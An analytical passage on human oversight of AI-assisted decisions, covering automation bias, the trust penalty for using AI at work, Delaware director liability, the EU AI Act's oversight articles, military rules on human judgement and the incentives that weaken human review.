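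Other research has found a penalty for using AI. In experiments reported in HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026), supervisors could accept an employee's account of the hours worked or demand proof. They accepted it 68% of the time if the employee had worked unaided and 24% of the time if the employee had used AI. Some of that suspicion was reasonable, since a person who used a chatbot may well have worked fewer hours than claimed. When the employer encouraged AI, the penalty shrank but did not disappear, according to HealthDay. People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers* reports that it was no longer statistically significant, which is consistent with a small remaining penalty.

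If both penalties operate in the same company, an ambitious manager is safest following the official model and keeping quiet about the chatbot. The researchers who ran the second set of experiments expect people to hide their use of AI. If admitting to using a chatbot would hurt an author, the author need not be dishonest to write a report like the one on the Chinese ship, which didn't disclose that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

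### Feeling less responsible

People check less when they feel the work belongs to someone else, and some companies now describe AI systems as staff. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its org or workflow charts. The researchers then had managers review and sign off five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

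The label made no clear difference across all the managers. But among those whose employers had put AI on the organisation chart, managers who believed the author was an AI employee caught roughly 37% of the errors, against 44% for those who believed it was a tool. They asked for an additional review about 72% of the time, against 50%. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Wiles told HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that such managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road".

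The finding needs replicating, because it comes from a subgroup of at most about 290 people, divided among three labels. But it fits what one manager told the researchers about an AI system's mistakes: "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Wiles and colleagues point out that nobody can discipline an AI system, so the responsibility managers stop feeling doesn't pass to anyone who can be held accountable.

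Vague instructions may have a similar effect. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an experiment, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people were paid more for reporting higher rolls of a die. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they told a machine what to report, about 75% of those who had to write explicit rules asked for honest reports, compared with 12% of those who set a dial between accuracy and profit. A chief executive who asks a chatbot for the strongest case for a merger is closer to setting the dial than to writing rules, because she has not told anyone to exaggerate the savings. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, likewise concludes that people may delegate responsibility strategically.

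### Company directors

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe shareholders. Its courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that it was good for the company. Shareholders who sue over a failed acquisition must first overcome this presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the deal or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If they can't, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. Directors may therefore follow a model or overrule it, provided they took reasonable care over the choice.

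Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person", such as a banker or lawyer, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

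The protection has limits. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. The chief financial officer had calculated whether a buyer could finance a purchase at $50 or $60 a share from the company's own cash flow, but not what the company was worth. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent, and held that a report protects directors only if it is relevant to the decision and deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance". A board can easily make the same mistake with an AI model by treating a sound answer to one question as the answer to another.

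Whether an AI system can be an expert under section 141(e) is an open question. The wording suggests it cannot, since the section refers to a "person", and Delaware's general definition of that word covers individuals and organisations, not software. A model also cannot lose a licence, be sued or answer questions under oath, as a human expert can. However, the section exists to encourage directors to seek good information, and it would be odd to protect a board that relied on a mediocre consultant but not one that relied on a model with a better record. A company can also select a model with care by testing it. Directors might argue that the expert is the firm that built the model, but a firm that sells a general chatbot has not given an opinion on a particular merger.

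The question will often not arise. If the finance director asks a chatbot for a valuation and puts it in a board paper, the directors are relying on a report from an officer, which the section plainly covers. They might lose the protection if they knew that the finance director had not checked the figure, so a board that does not ask where a number came from may be in a safer legal position than one that asks and gets a bad answer. The open question matters most when directors consult a chatbot themselves. Even then they would lose only the extra protection, and the business judgment rule would still apply if they had informed themselves properly in other ways.

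The provision protects directors but not officers. A chief executive who also sits on the board can use it for votes as a director, but not for decisions made as an executive.

Directors seldom pay damages for a careless decision. After the Trans Union case, Delaware let companies use their charters to exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies did. Delaware's courts are also lenient about omission errors, holding directors liable for failing to oversee a company only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no effort to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let shareholders sue the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A board whose dashboard failed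 to show a problem would probably not be liable, because it did have a system.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, mainly places obligations on the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

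Awareness of automation bias does not reliably prevent it. Skitka's students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions after a lesson on it. The developer also has no influence over the customer's bonuses and deadlines, which may affect decisions more than anything the system displays. Article 26 of the EU AI Act addresses these pressures more directly because it requires that the people overseeing a system have authority as well as training, but an employee with formal authority to override a system can still lose money by doing so.

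These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Most boardroom use probably falls outside the list, which mainly concerns decisions about individuals, not strategy. The list includes AI that screens job applicants, helps decide on promotions and dismissals, scores people's credit or assesses whether they qualify for public benefits, including medical treatment. It also covers some uses in policing, migration, courts and critical infrastructure. Software that recommends which of a plant's workers to dismiss is on the list, but an AI forecast of the savings from closing the plant is not. A model that advises a minister on whether to close a hospital probably isn't covered either. The Act also excludes AI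 used only for military purposes.

The largest decisions are therefore the least regulated. There is some logic to this, because a board can hire advisers and take its time, while a rejected job applicant can't question the company's model. But workers who lose their jobs when a factory closes because of a bad forecast are no more able to question the model than the applicant is.

### Military rules on human judgement

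The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, applies the phrase to all military AI and stresses that people remain responsible when a system is autonomous. However, the directive governs weapon systems, and software that recommends targets for a person to approve can influence a strike without being a weapon.

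The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, addresses the problem more directly. Under one clause, states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Including the people who approve its use is sensible, since they often have the power to stop a mistake. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and such training would have done little for the commanders in the case of the Chinese ship, who had no reason to think they were using AI.

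On 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed these gaps before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body that holds hearings but does not write laws. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to intervene. An officer who had to approve 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, alone and without a break, would have less than a minute and a half for each.

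Other witnesses focused on reviewing what had happened afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law doesn't currently require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to check how often AI-assisted systems had correctly identified their targets. He also cautioned against blaming AI for everything, because commanders decide what level of civilian harm a machine's limits allow.

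### A real check, or someone to blame?

Nearly all of these rules depend on a person who could have rejected the model's advice. Supporters of naming this person argue that somebody must answer for the result, and that people examine advice more carefully when they expect to have to justify how they reached a decision. Some experiments with students support the second claim. Critics reply that the person often has no real chance of catching the error and mostly absorbs the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

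Kahn thinks putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but she doesn't conclude that people should always have more control. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer does better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. Militaries also assign responsibility when a ship runs aground, whether or not a particular officer could have prevented it. On this view, responsibility doesn't depend on anyone steering at the time, and it gives an organisation a reason to train people and test its equipment. This works badly unless responsibility extends beyond the officer who pressed the button to the people who chose the equipment and set the pace.

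The evidence that a human reviewer improves decisions is weak. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found that people were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations than the better ones, and that their corrections lowered the quality of the final decisions. However, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust it. Giving a human the final say may therefore be worthwhile even if it makes each decision slightly worse, because the organisation might otherwise not use the better method at all. But this benefit is not the safety that the public imagines when a minister promises that a person will always decide.

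Better models may weaken human review further. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the harder and more expensive it is to motivate people to oversee it, according to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a bonus whenever the result is good, and a proper check takes effort that he values at 500. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises his chance of the bonus by at most 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 5,000 to make checking worthwhile. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least 50,000, and the firm pays it almost every time. Few firms will do that, so the reviewer signs without checking and is still the named approver when a rare error occurs.

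In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026), Dan Summers accepts that armed forces can't keep their present form of human oversight of targeting at the speed of AI. He wants them to redesign it, with governments agreeing in advance which judgements must stay human. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Summers emphasises the second question, which no fixed rule can settle. A board could divide its work similarly, keeping its directors' time for judgements such as whether the company should be in a business at all, instead of having them initial every forecast.

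With enough decisions, an organisation can test whether the person it names as responsible is catching the model's errors. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time and an approver catches half of its errors. She would reject about 5 of 200 recommendations, and the chance of her rejecting none is below 1%. An approver who has signed 200 in a row is therefore almost certainly catching fewer than half the errors. Ten approvals in a row by a chief executive are too few to judge by, because an approver who catches half the errors would do the same 78% of the time. For rare decisions, the company has to look instead at how long the executive had, what she could see besides the recommendation, and how refusing would have affected her bonus.
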